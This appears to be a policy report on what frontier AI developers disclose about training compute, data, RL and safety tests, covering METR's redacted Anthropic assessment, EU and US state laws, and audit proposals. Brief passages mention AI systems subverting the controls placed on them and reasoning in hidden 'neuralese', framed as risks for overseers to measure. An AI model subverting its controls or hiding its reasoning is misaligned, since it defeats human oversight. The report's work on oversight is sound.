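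Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to measure. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions, but thought they were worth accepting to get the assessment at all.

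### Calls to see the full version

Lawmakers could read the redacted evidence without publishing it. The journalist Kelsey Piper called for Congress to subpoena documents from Anthropic. Mowshowitz agreed and suggested requesting the full METR report and whatever else the company knows about the subject.

On November 27, Britain's House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard to verify. She called this a trade-off that Anthropic would continue to assess.

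The committee's chair replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11 and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

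His distinction answers much of Anthropic's stated objection, which was about helping other developers. A confidential copy could still leak, and the committee would need advisers who could interpret the data, since even METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure what some of it meant. Anthropic's view of what it can safely release may also be changing. On the day it refused the committee, it published its pretraining losses, which Nathan Calvin had suspected were in the unredacted report.

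## Which published figures would help rivals or malicious actors?

Anthropic redacted METR's assessment because the details could help other developers work faster. That reason is much stronger for some figures than for others. Publishing amounts, such as total training compute, would help rivals a little and malicious actors hardly at all. Details of method, such as how a developer filters its data or designs its RL tasks, would help rivals far more, and a few would also help malicious actors.

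### Four reasons for secrecy

Competitors could use published figures to copy work they didn't pay for. Pachocki acknowledged a competitive disadvantage when he published OpenAI's losses. Google warned more broadly that rivals could combine even FLOP and parameter counts with other details. Under US trade secret law, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information is protected only if it is not generally known, it is valuable for that reason, and its owner takes reasonable care to hide it. Information that outsiders can readily find out does not qualify, which would rule out the size of an open-weight model. The compute behind a closed model might qualify, since outsiders can estimate it only to within a factor of about 10.

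Anthropic's reason for its redactions can also be read as a fear of speeding up a race between AI developers. A company with this fear would withhold a discovery even if publishing it would lose no customers, because publication would let every developer reach dangerous capabilities sooner, with less time to prepare. In practice, protecting a commercial advantage and avoiding a race lead to the same redactions, so a reader usually can't tell which motive was behind them.

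Fear of spreading a dangerous capability has a longer history. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the weights of its larger GPT-2 models because people could use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) recounts that OpenAI called the gradual release that followed "an experiment in responsible disclosure". But the weights would have given anyone the capability directly, which a parameter count does not do.

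Companies have little incentive to cite legal exposure over data as a reason for withholding figures, because admitting that they hid their sources from copyright owners would give those owners an argument in court. The clearest statement of this reason comes from the transparency index's researchers, who suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure. It applies only to figures about data, and it gives companies a motive to keep them from courts and regulators as well as from competitors.

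### Amounts, recipes and proof

An *amount* is how much of something a developer used, such as 10²⁶ FLOP. A *recipe* is which text the developer used, in what order, and with which settings. A figure can also be *proof* that an approach works at all, which helps a rival decide where to spend its money.

A rival who knows only the size of an efficiency gain learns that a very valuable training method exists, but not how it works. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI startup Magic matched the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $0.5 million. At the same price per operation, DeepSeek's run would cost about $25 million.

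Evidence that something works can help a rival more than exact figures. Raschka welcomed OpenAI's loss curve as evidence from inside a closed lab that pretraining was not reaching a plateau. A developer that had doubted this now has a reason to invest in better pretraining, though it still has to find out what OpenAI changed.

The o1 charts of September 2024 are a more awkward case for the companies. OpenAI published their rising lines without compute figures, and four months later DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1. The timing doesn't show that the charts helped, because DeepSeek may already have been working on the method, and o1 itself was proof that something had worked. But R1 does show that a strong follower could manage without the compute figures. If OpenAI had mainly been worried about a race, it would have had more reason to withhold the rising lines than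 the compute figures.

### Is data the more valuable secret?

Patel and Han's small-scale experiments show the value of two kinds of recipe, model designs and training text collections. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The oldest text collection, OpenWebText, has only about 9 billion tokens, taken from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Newer collections draw on the whole web and use more sophisticated filters, such as a classifier trained to predict which pages will improve a model.

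Six years of better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. If the gains multiply, a follower with only the data methods would need 1/12 of the original compute, and one with both would need about 1/44.

This suggests that a developer should guard its data methods more closely than its model designs, but the result may not hold for the largest models. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is ten million times larger than the ones Patel and Han tested. Small models have little capacity, so poor text harms them a lot, whereas a large model may learn more from a huge, messy collection. Strict filtering could also leave so little text that the developer would have to repeat it dozens of times, which hurts performance.

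Patel and Han argue that better designs may be valuable mainly because they make large runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting the work into memory. Small experiments can't measure this benefit. A rival with 100,000 chips might gain more from knowing how to keep a long run from failing than from a better filter. Patel and Han also used only public data and methods and did not test synthetic data, so their figures measure the value of past published advances rather than today's secrets.

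### How much could a follower save?

A company that already knows what works can skip some of the experiments the leader ran to find out. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on final runs, which produce the released models, with their total spending on research compute. Research spending for MiniMax and Z.ai comes from their share-sale documents, and the OpenAI figures are earlier estimates by Epoch AI. The last column divides total research spending by the cost of the final runs.

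| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Total divided by final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

A follower that only had to repeat OpenAI's final runs would spend about a tenth as much as OpenAI did. The real saving would be smaller, because the other 90% also paid for things a follower may need, such as synthetic data. If half of that other spending went on experiments a follower could skip, the follower would still need $2.7 billion of the $5 billion. IBM's costs for Granite also suggest the saving would be limited, since the search for good training settings took only a fifth of them.

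Followers who copy successfully should spend a larger share on final runs than leaders do. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's result also depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Without them, its share falls to 12.2% (90% range: 6.4% to 23.5%). That estimate is too low because Denain and Wu could not also remove the research spending on Hailuo. They also measured money rather than operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so they probably make up a smaller share of the operations than of the cost.

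Three uncertain cases can't show how much followers save, let alone where any savings come from. Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for *distillation*, or training one model on another's answers, which requires no published figures. In testimony to a US Senate panel, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) said that several other factors matter at least as much as distillation in helping Chinese companies catch up, including real innovation by Chinese engineers. US companies are also vulnerable to hacking and to insiders who pass on secrets.

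### Recipes are hard to keep secret

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how developers could protect their methods. It cites an estimate that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a rival who obtained two years' worth of methods would need an eighth of the compute for the same performance.

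The RAND researchers identified 44 ways such knowledge could get out. Weights are large files that a company can keep on guarded servers, but someone can convey an important method in a few lines of code or a short conversation. The experts they consulted judged it highly feasible for even the least capable attackers to spy through people or exploit weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures. Keeping methods from the most capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on travel and remote work. Leaving a number out of a model report takes almost no effort by comparison, but it protects very little if the company's researchers discuss the method at a conference.

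The RAND framework leaves each company to decide which methods to protect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that governments may need to restrict publication of the riskiest ones. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) favors openness, citing computer security, where companies also argued that it would discourage innovation. Openness grew anyway, and does not appear to have seriously harmed the industry.

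### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that what worked for computer security will work for AI. When a researcher publishes a software flaw, the vendor can often fix it within weeks and send the fix to every user automatically. Publication helps defenders much less when there is no easy fix. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge, for example, doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice, that a software patch can't change. Criminals have used a cloned voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone.

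Their framework weighs this defensive value against what attackers gain. Attackers gain little if they can't apply the knowledge, or if they would have discovered it or got it from one another anyway. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what is disclosed. A deep scientific insight helps highly skilled readers, working code helps less skilled ones, and trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

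Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and released their version to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that a defender has to consider everyone who might do harm, not just the most capable. They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same result, and ask researchers to choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases.

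Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers deliberate misuse, but not the effect of a race between developers or the value of openness in holding companies to account. They were also writing about research results and code, which contain far more usable knowledge than most figures in a model report.

### The figures one by one

The table extends their two questions to rivals as well as attackers: what could readers already get, and what could they do with it? The ratings are judgments.

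| Figure | Who would gain, and what | What they would still lack | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | Rivals: a budget to aim for | Chips, money and methods | Low |
| Parameters | Rivals and large customers: the rough cost of running the model | The design and the weights | Low |
| Training tokens | Rivals: how much text to use for a given size | The text | Low |
| Data mix | Rivals: which kinds of text to favor | The text and the filters | Medium |
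| RL share of compute | Rivals: whether to move compute into RL | Good tasks and ways to grade them | Medium |
| RL environments | Rivals, and attackers if the tasks involve hacking: ready-made training tasks | A strong starting model, which they can download | Low for a count, high for full designs |
| Loss curve | Rivals: a leader's pace, and proof that pretraining still pays | The compute and methods behind it | Low to medium |
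| Hazardous-test scores | Thieves: which model to target | The model, or a way past its safeguards | Low if released, medium if secret |

A malicious group could do almost nothing with a compute total. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $225 million, assuming 25% utilization and $2 an hour for an H100-class chip. A group that couldn't afford this would do better to download an open-weight model, and one that could would also need engineers, who could estimate for themselves how much compute to use.

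Google's point about combining figures has some merit. Suppose a developer disclosed 10²⁶ FLOP, 50 trillion tokens and 3 trillion parameters. Dividing the compute by six times the tokens gives about 330 billion active parameters, so the model would use roughly a ninth of its parameters for each token. A rival would otherwise have to guess that design choice or test it. The number of active parameters also indicates how much computation each answer takes, which would help competitors estimate the developer's profit margin and large customers bargain over price. These disclosures would hurt the developer commercially, but that harm has little to do with safety.

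The risk of publishing information about training data depends on the level of detail. Disclosing that 30% of the text is code tells rivals something about the data mix but tells copyright owners almost nothing. A list of websites and books is more useful to copyright owners. The filtering rules could help someone plant harmful text in the training data, and *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends keeping them confidential for that reason. None of these risks justifies withholding the token count.

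The RL share is more sensitive than total compute because outsiders can't estimate it for closed models. A rival that learned the right share would still have to build good tasks, and the designs of those tasks are the most sensitive item in the table. Anthropic has disclosed that it uses thousands of environments, which gives rivals little beyond a sense of scale. But a full environment for training a model to break into computers, with an automatic grader, could help an attacker improve an open-weight model directly.

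A loss curve becomes less useful to rivals as it ages, so OpenAI gives up an advantage mainly by publishing the newest points. If OpenAI had disclosed in September 2024 that o1's pretraining loss was the same as GPT-4o's, rivals would have learned that the jump in reasoning came almost entirely from later training. By November 2026 every major developer was training reasoning models and would have learned little from that part of the curve.

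Anyone can try a released model, so attackers learn little from its test scores that they couldn't find out themselves. They could learn more from scores for secret models. Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, describe models that companies use internally for months before the public sees anything comparable, and that are the first to develop dangerous skills in hacking and biology. A foreign intelligence service could learn from a high score that one of these models is worth stealing. Governments and software makers could also learn from it that they need to prepare, a defensive benefit that a parameter count doesn't have. *On closed-door AI safety research* accepts that labs should withhold hazardous results, but asks for better ways to distinguish this from unjustified hoarding. Hazard is a weak reason to withhold a single percentage that reveals none of the questions or answers.

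### Could secrecy speed up the race?

Rivals that can't see a competitor's figures have to plan from estimates. The highest outside estimate of Claude Mythos Preview's compute may be at least 13 times too high, and a rival that used it to match the model would plan a far larger training run than it needed. Unreleased models add to the uncertainty, because a company that compares itself with its competitors' public releases can't tell how far behind it is. If it fears that it is far behind, it may cut its safety tests short to catch up.

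This argument is about incentives, and accurate figures could also make a race worse. They reassure a rival only if they show that the leader is closer, or moving more slowly, than the rival feared. The acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's losses could just as easily lead a competitor to speed up.

The units that thezvi was willing to accept at first can't be compared across companies, because a rival can't measure its own models on the same private code. That protects OpenAI, but it also means the curve can't correct a false belief about which company has the better pretrained model.

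Other companies have responded in only one case so far. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped the field would agree on common limits, and Anthropic published its own losses twelve days after OpenAI did. Outsiders don't know whether either company also changed the size or timing of its next training run.

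## What must developers disclose by law, and to whom?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the frontier AI laws of California and New York require a developer to tell the public how much compute it used to train a model or how many parameters the model has. EU regulators can demand both figures in confidence. The two state laws cover only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, but they don't require developers to report the number to anyone. The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments.

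### What the EU requires

Article 53 of the EU AI Act sets out the main disclosure duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. A developer must document how it trained and tested its model, and show regulators this documentation on request. It must give businesses that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

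Training compute helps determine which duties apply. According to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*, the Commission looks first at whether a model took more than 10²³ FLOP to train when deciding if it is general-purpose. That is about a third of GPT-3's total. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also document its evaluation methods and results in detail. Developers of free and open-source models without systemic risk need only the copyright policy and the public summary. DeepSeek's V3, at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is below the 10²⁵ threshold, while Llama 3.1 405B exceeds it almost fourfold.

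Under the Act's Annex XI, as reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the documentation for regulators must include the training compute, the training time and the known or estimated energy use. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose *Model Documentation Form* specifies how precise each figure must be and who can see it. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can obtain the parameter count and training compute to at least two significant figures. National regulators can obtain only a range for the parameters and an order of magnitude for the compute. Business customers receive the parameter range but no compute figure.

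These coarser figures conceal large differences between frontier models. The highest parameter range is "more than 1 trillion", so a customer can't distinguish a model with 1.5 trillion parameters from one with 10 trillion. Training runs of 8 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would both round to 10²⁵, although only the second exceeds the threshold for systemic risk.

The AI Office receives information from the form only on request. It must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and it can ask only for items strictly necessary for its work. It must also protect any trade secrets it receives.

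The form has no separate line for RL compute, but the AI Office could sometimes estimate it from other figures, including the number of operations the model needs for a standard task such as generating 100,000 tokens. Suppose a developer reports 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for that task, 50 trillion training tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the model has about 200 billion active parameters. Training on 50 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which leaves the other half of the total for RL and any repeated passes over the text.

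The AI Office could also check the total against the number of chip-days, which developers report on the form by type of chip. If the same developer reported 9 million H100-days, the total would mean that its chips ran at only about 16% of their peak speed. That is well below the usual range for large runs, so the AI Office would have reason to ask whether the developer had left some training out of the total.

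The public gets much less. The published training-content summaries for GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro give only an open-ended range for the amount of text. The requirement has still had some effect, since Astra's system card gives no token count.

### California's transparency reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, counting any later fine-tuning and RL. A developer that releases such a model must publish a transparency report. The basic version gives the developer's website and contact method, along with the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use.

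Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information.

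A company can therefore comply without disclosing a model's training compute, its parameter count or the share of compute used for reinforcement learning. It must summarize its risk assessments, but the law doesn't specifically require details such as the number of attempts per question or the conditions under which human experts took the same test. An older California law separately requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data.

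The state government receives some information that the public doesn't. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The requirement covers unreleased models, such as Anthropic's Model 2, if they exceed the threshold. The summaries are exempt from public records requests.

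SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without revealing what it protects, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law doesn't require them to send that text to the state.

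The redaction rule applies only to documents that developers publish to comply with the law. It wouldn't cover METR's assessment of Anthropic, which METR published under a contract that let the company make redactions. It also doesn't apply to figures that were never in the document, so a developer that blacks out its training compute has to explain why, but one that omits it or plots it on an unlabeled axis does not. The rule could therefore encourage a cautious company to omit a figure rather than visibly redact it, which would leave readers knowing less.

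SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Large developers that break the publication, reporting or honesty rules face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. The maximum penalty per violation is less than half a percent of the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, which is roughly $225 million.

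### New York's law from January 2027

New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* gives January 1, 2027 as the effective date of the act's transparency rules.

The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of California's law, including the 10²⁶ threshold, the contents of the transparency report and the redaction rules. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, it also narrows the group of large developers with extra duties by replacing a compute test with a revenue test. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

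New York requires more than California in two ways that could reveal more information. First, large frontier developers must file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement covers ownership and contact details, not compute, but the office must publish a list of the companies that have filed. Only a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations counts as a frontier developer, so the public can infer from a correct filing that the company has at least one such model. The public can't infer which model it is or how far it exceeds the threshold.

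Second, the office can consider additional reporting and publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It might therefore be able to require compute figures without new legislation, though a company could argue that its power doesn't extend that far.

### Federal rules and the White House Accord

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed federal agencies to require reports from developers of powerful AI systems, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Action Plan*. The order used the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that California and New York later adopted.

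Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Officials can learn what a model can do from these tests, but not how much compute went into it.

On September 29, 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks companies to set up:

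- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The external auditor might well see compute figures and test methods, but the reports go to the company's own board. None of the four layers gives the public or a regulator a right to any figure. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could eventually include reporting standards.

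The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

Congress could also override the state laws. A House draft from June would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override them, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). After the November midterms, Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought a federal standard was possible (*What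 the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). If Congress overrode the state laws without setting its own disclosure rules, the public would lose its legal right to the risk summaries that California requires.

### Who receives each figure

The table shows what the EU and state laws require. "No" means that a developer may choose whether to disclose the figure. The New York entries apply from January 2027.

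| Figure | Public | EU AI Office, on request | EU national regulators, on request | EU business customers | California and New York regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No | No |
| Parameters | No | Two significant figures | Range | Range | No |
| Amount of training data | Broad band, under EU law | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Same band as the public | No |
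| RL compute | No | Only within the total | Only within the total | No | No |
| Test methods and results | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, under state law | Yes, in more detail for systemic-risk models | Yes, in more detail for systemic-risk models | Enough to understand the model's limits | Summaries for internal use of models |

### A threshold that outsiders cannot check

Developers have to work out whether their own models are above a compute threshold, because only they have the full records. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ for RL. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ makes the model a frontier model in California, but a developer that forgot to count RL would conclude that it wasn't. Outsiders would be unlikely to catch the mistake, because their compute estimates for large closed models are too rough. If the developer publishes no transparency report,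 outsiders can't tell whether it has broken the law or never had to publish one.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is easier to apply to the largest models. If outsiders estimate a model's training compute at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and could be off by a factor of 10, the low end of their range, 5 × 10²⁵, is still five times the threshold.

California's law offers two partial remedies. It protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, so an employee with access to the records could expose a false total. It also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered.

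Even an accurate compute total may be a poor guide to which models are dangerous. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, as Sam McCandlish said, SB 53 required no transparency report for them, however capable they were. The state laws also don't mention compute used for experiments or to generate synthetic training data.

Inference compute weakens the threshold further, because it can raise a model's scores a great deal, as on OpenAI's o1 chart, without adding to its training total. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP stays below California's threshold whether its developer lets it try a problem once or 100 times. If the model has 200 billion active parameters and generates 10,000 tokens per attempt, 100 attempts take about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. The developer could run 100 attempts on each of 250 million problems, which would use about 10²⁶ operations, and none of them would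 count toward the threshold.

The EU form covers inference, but only the compute used for a standard task. A regulator could use that figure to compare how much compute two models take to run. To judge what either model can do, the regulator would also need to know how many tokens and attempts the developer allows on a hard problem.

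## Which figures should go to the public, to evaluators and to governments?

Existing laws entitle the public to very few of the figures that outsiders need. A better rule could require developers to publish some figures and give others only to evaluators or governments, which can keep them confidential. To decide who should receive a figure, rule-makers can ask whether it would change a judgment about safety, whether anyone can check it, and what a rival or an attacker would gain from it.

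### Three tests for a disclosure rule

A figure matters for safety if a decision could depend on it. The number of attempts behind a hacking score matters because extra attempts can raise the score enough for a company to add safeguards that it would otherwise skip. The number of layers in the model probably doesn't matter. Some figures can inform a decision only when read alongside others. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an analyst who praised OpenAI for publishing its tests of biological risk but couldn't tell from the multiple-choice results whether o1-preview met the company's own definition of "high risk".

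A disclosure rule rewards the least honest company if nobody can check the figures. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, but only someone with access to the training records can check a compute total. Other figures are judgments, such as METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. A rule should require a range and the reasoning behind each of these judgments.

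A figure isn't worth collecting if it wouldn't change any decision. Amounts such as total compute would help rivals and attackers far less than training methods or hazardous test material would. The risk also depends on who receives the figure, so one that would help a rival can still go to an evaluator who will keep it secret.

### What the main proposals would publish

The most open proposal is *Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. It describes an agreement between the United States and China under which everyone could see anything an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs. Model weights, customer data and a few other items would stay protected. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, welcomed the idea because of her experience with the alternative at METR.

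*What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (June 2025) sets out METR's views on what information outsiders need. In early 2026, METR sent four companies a questionnaire for its Frontier Risk Report. According to Cotra, every question needed an obvious link to the risk that AI systems act against their developers' wishes. METR could ask whether models reasoned in "neuralese" instead of English, but not for a detailed description of how they were trained. All four companies said they did not use designs that allow reasoning in neuralese. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss them. A fixed questionnaire is therefore better for checking known worries than for finding new ones. Cotra concedes that total transparency would wipe out very valuable intellectual property and much of the US lead over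 China, and expects a more limited system based on outside auditors.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publication alone can't establish trust, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It proposes giving auditors secure access to a company's staff, its training processes and records of how it divides its compute. The auditors would check the company's safety claims and judge its practices against outside standards. The company's board and executives would receive the full audit report, as would regulators in some cases, while the public would get a summary or redacted version.

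Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They recommend AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, for frontier developers generally. They want the leading developers to soon reach AAL-2, which requires deeper access, less reliance on the company's own statements and a review of the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic had the deep access that AAL-2 requires, but it covered only one question.

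Cotra thinks much of the talk of auditing is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants investigators to produce new evidence first. Publishing that evidence also helps other developers, who find it legally and socially difficult to share safety details in private. Her objection doesn't apply to claims such as "we used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP" or "each model had five attempts", which are precise enough for an auditor to check today. But the public needs the evidence for vaguer claims, such as that a model is unlikely to undermine its developer.

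Proposals mostly have governments receive figures in confidence. In a March 2025 comment to the US government, METR suggested that it prepare to require reports of training runs and deployments above some scale, if circumstances warranted it, and that it measure how far leading developers had automated their research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) turns the second idea into specific metrics. It suggests four for confidential reporting to governments: how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, how often AI systems subvert the controls on them, how the company distributes its compute, and how its research spending divides between capital and staff. Outside researchers could estimate compute distribution and researcher headcount from public sources.

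| Proposal | What it would disclose | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Plan A* | Nearly all AI research | Everyone | As the research happens |
| Cotra's "evidence transparency" | The evidence behind outside investigations | The public, except for redactions | With each investigation's conclusions |
| Frontier AI auditing | Audit conclusions and reasoning | Summary to the public, full report to the board and sometimes regulators | Periodically, after major changes, and by continuous monitoring |
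| Metrics of research automation | Staff time, compute, spending, incidents | Companies themselves, with selected figures to governments or auditors | Repeatedly, to show trends |
| METR's 2025 comment | Large training runs and deployments | The US government | If circumstances warrant it |

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might receive industry-wide totals instead of each company's figures. But when few companies report, each can use the total to learn about its rivals' figures. If three companies report a combined 600 incidents and one of them had 100, it knows the other two had 500 between them. With only two companies, each could work out the other's exact figure. A regulator that publishes totals should therefore wait until enough companies report, or round them.

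### Ways to reveal less than the full figure

A *range* works best when the regulator sets its limits. A company that sets them itself can choose a range that is technically correct but misleading, such as "less than 2" for an estimate of 1.97. Splitting each power of ten into ranges of 1 to 3 and 3 to 10 gives them nearly equal widths on a log axis and puts boundaries at the legal thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Each range also needs an upper limit, which the EU's "more than 10 trillion tokens" lacks.

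A *ratio to a named earlier model* shows growth without revealing the amounts, as long as the earlier model's figure is secret. If a developer wrote that its model used 26 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, readers could multiply by Meta's published total and get 10²⁷ FLOP. Errors also compound when several ratios are multiplied together. If each of three successive ratios is 20% too high, the overall growth will look 73% higher than it was.

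Ratios alone can also support surprising inferences. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a METR note from July 2026, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implied coding agents alone had more than doubled what individual researchers could do. Kwa did not need the absolute amount of code, which Anthropic had not published.

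With *delayed release*, the company publishes the exact figure once the figure has lost most of its competitive value. This suits historical trends, such as a loss curve or the growth of RL. A delayed figure comes too late to help decide whether a new model is safe to release, so an evaluator or regulator would need it at the start of the delay.

A common held-out test set would make pretraining losses comparable. An independent body would collect text that no developer had trained on, run each model on it and report the loss per character, since models use different tokenizers. The body would have to replace the text regularly in case it leaked and developers trained on it. It would also need access to the models' token probabilities, either through a secure connection or on the developer's premises.

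The remaining option is *confidential access with a public verdict*, as in METR's work at Anthropic. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that this work involved six evaluators. Under this option, the public learns only the evaluator's conclusions that the company allows to be published.

Sharing figures in confidence also creates another place they can leak from. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each secret model an animal codename. Only the researchers who test a model can see its answers. Staff are wary of confirming that they lack access to something, because a rival could draw conclusions by elimination. METR still had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information. A rule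 that sends figures to several evaluators should require precautions like METR's from all of them.

### What "between 1 and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of it RL" would tell people

If a developer published that phrase about a new model, readers would know that RL took between 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP and that the rest of training took between 6.7 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. The total would then be between 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An estimate of 1.7 × 10²⁶, the middle of that range on a log scale, would be within a factor of 1.7 of the true total. Outsiders can usually estimate a closed model's compute only to within a factor of 10.

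A reader could conclude that the model's training compute is at least ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and that the model counts as a frontier model in California (if the range excludes exactly 10²⁶). If the total is below 1.5 × 10²⁶, the model passes California's threshold only because the law counts RL. The reader could also conclude that RL has limited room to grow without a much larger training budget, since ten times as much RL would make the total four times as large.

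The range is much less informative about trends. Suppose the developer's previous model used between 3 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of it for RL. Total compute might have grown tenfold or hardly at all, and RL compute might have grown between 3.3-fold and 33-fold.

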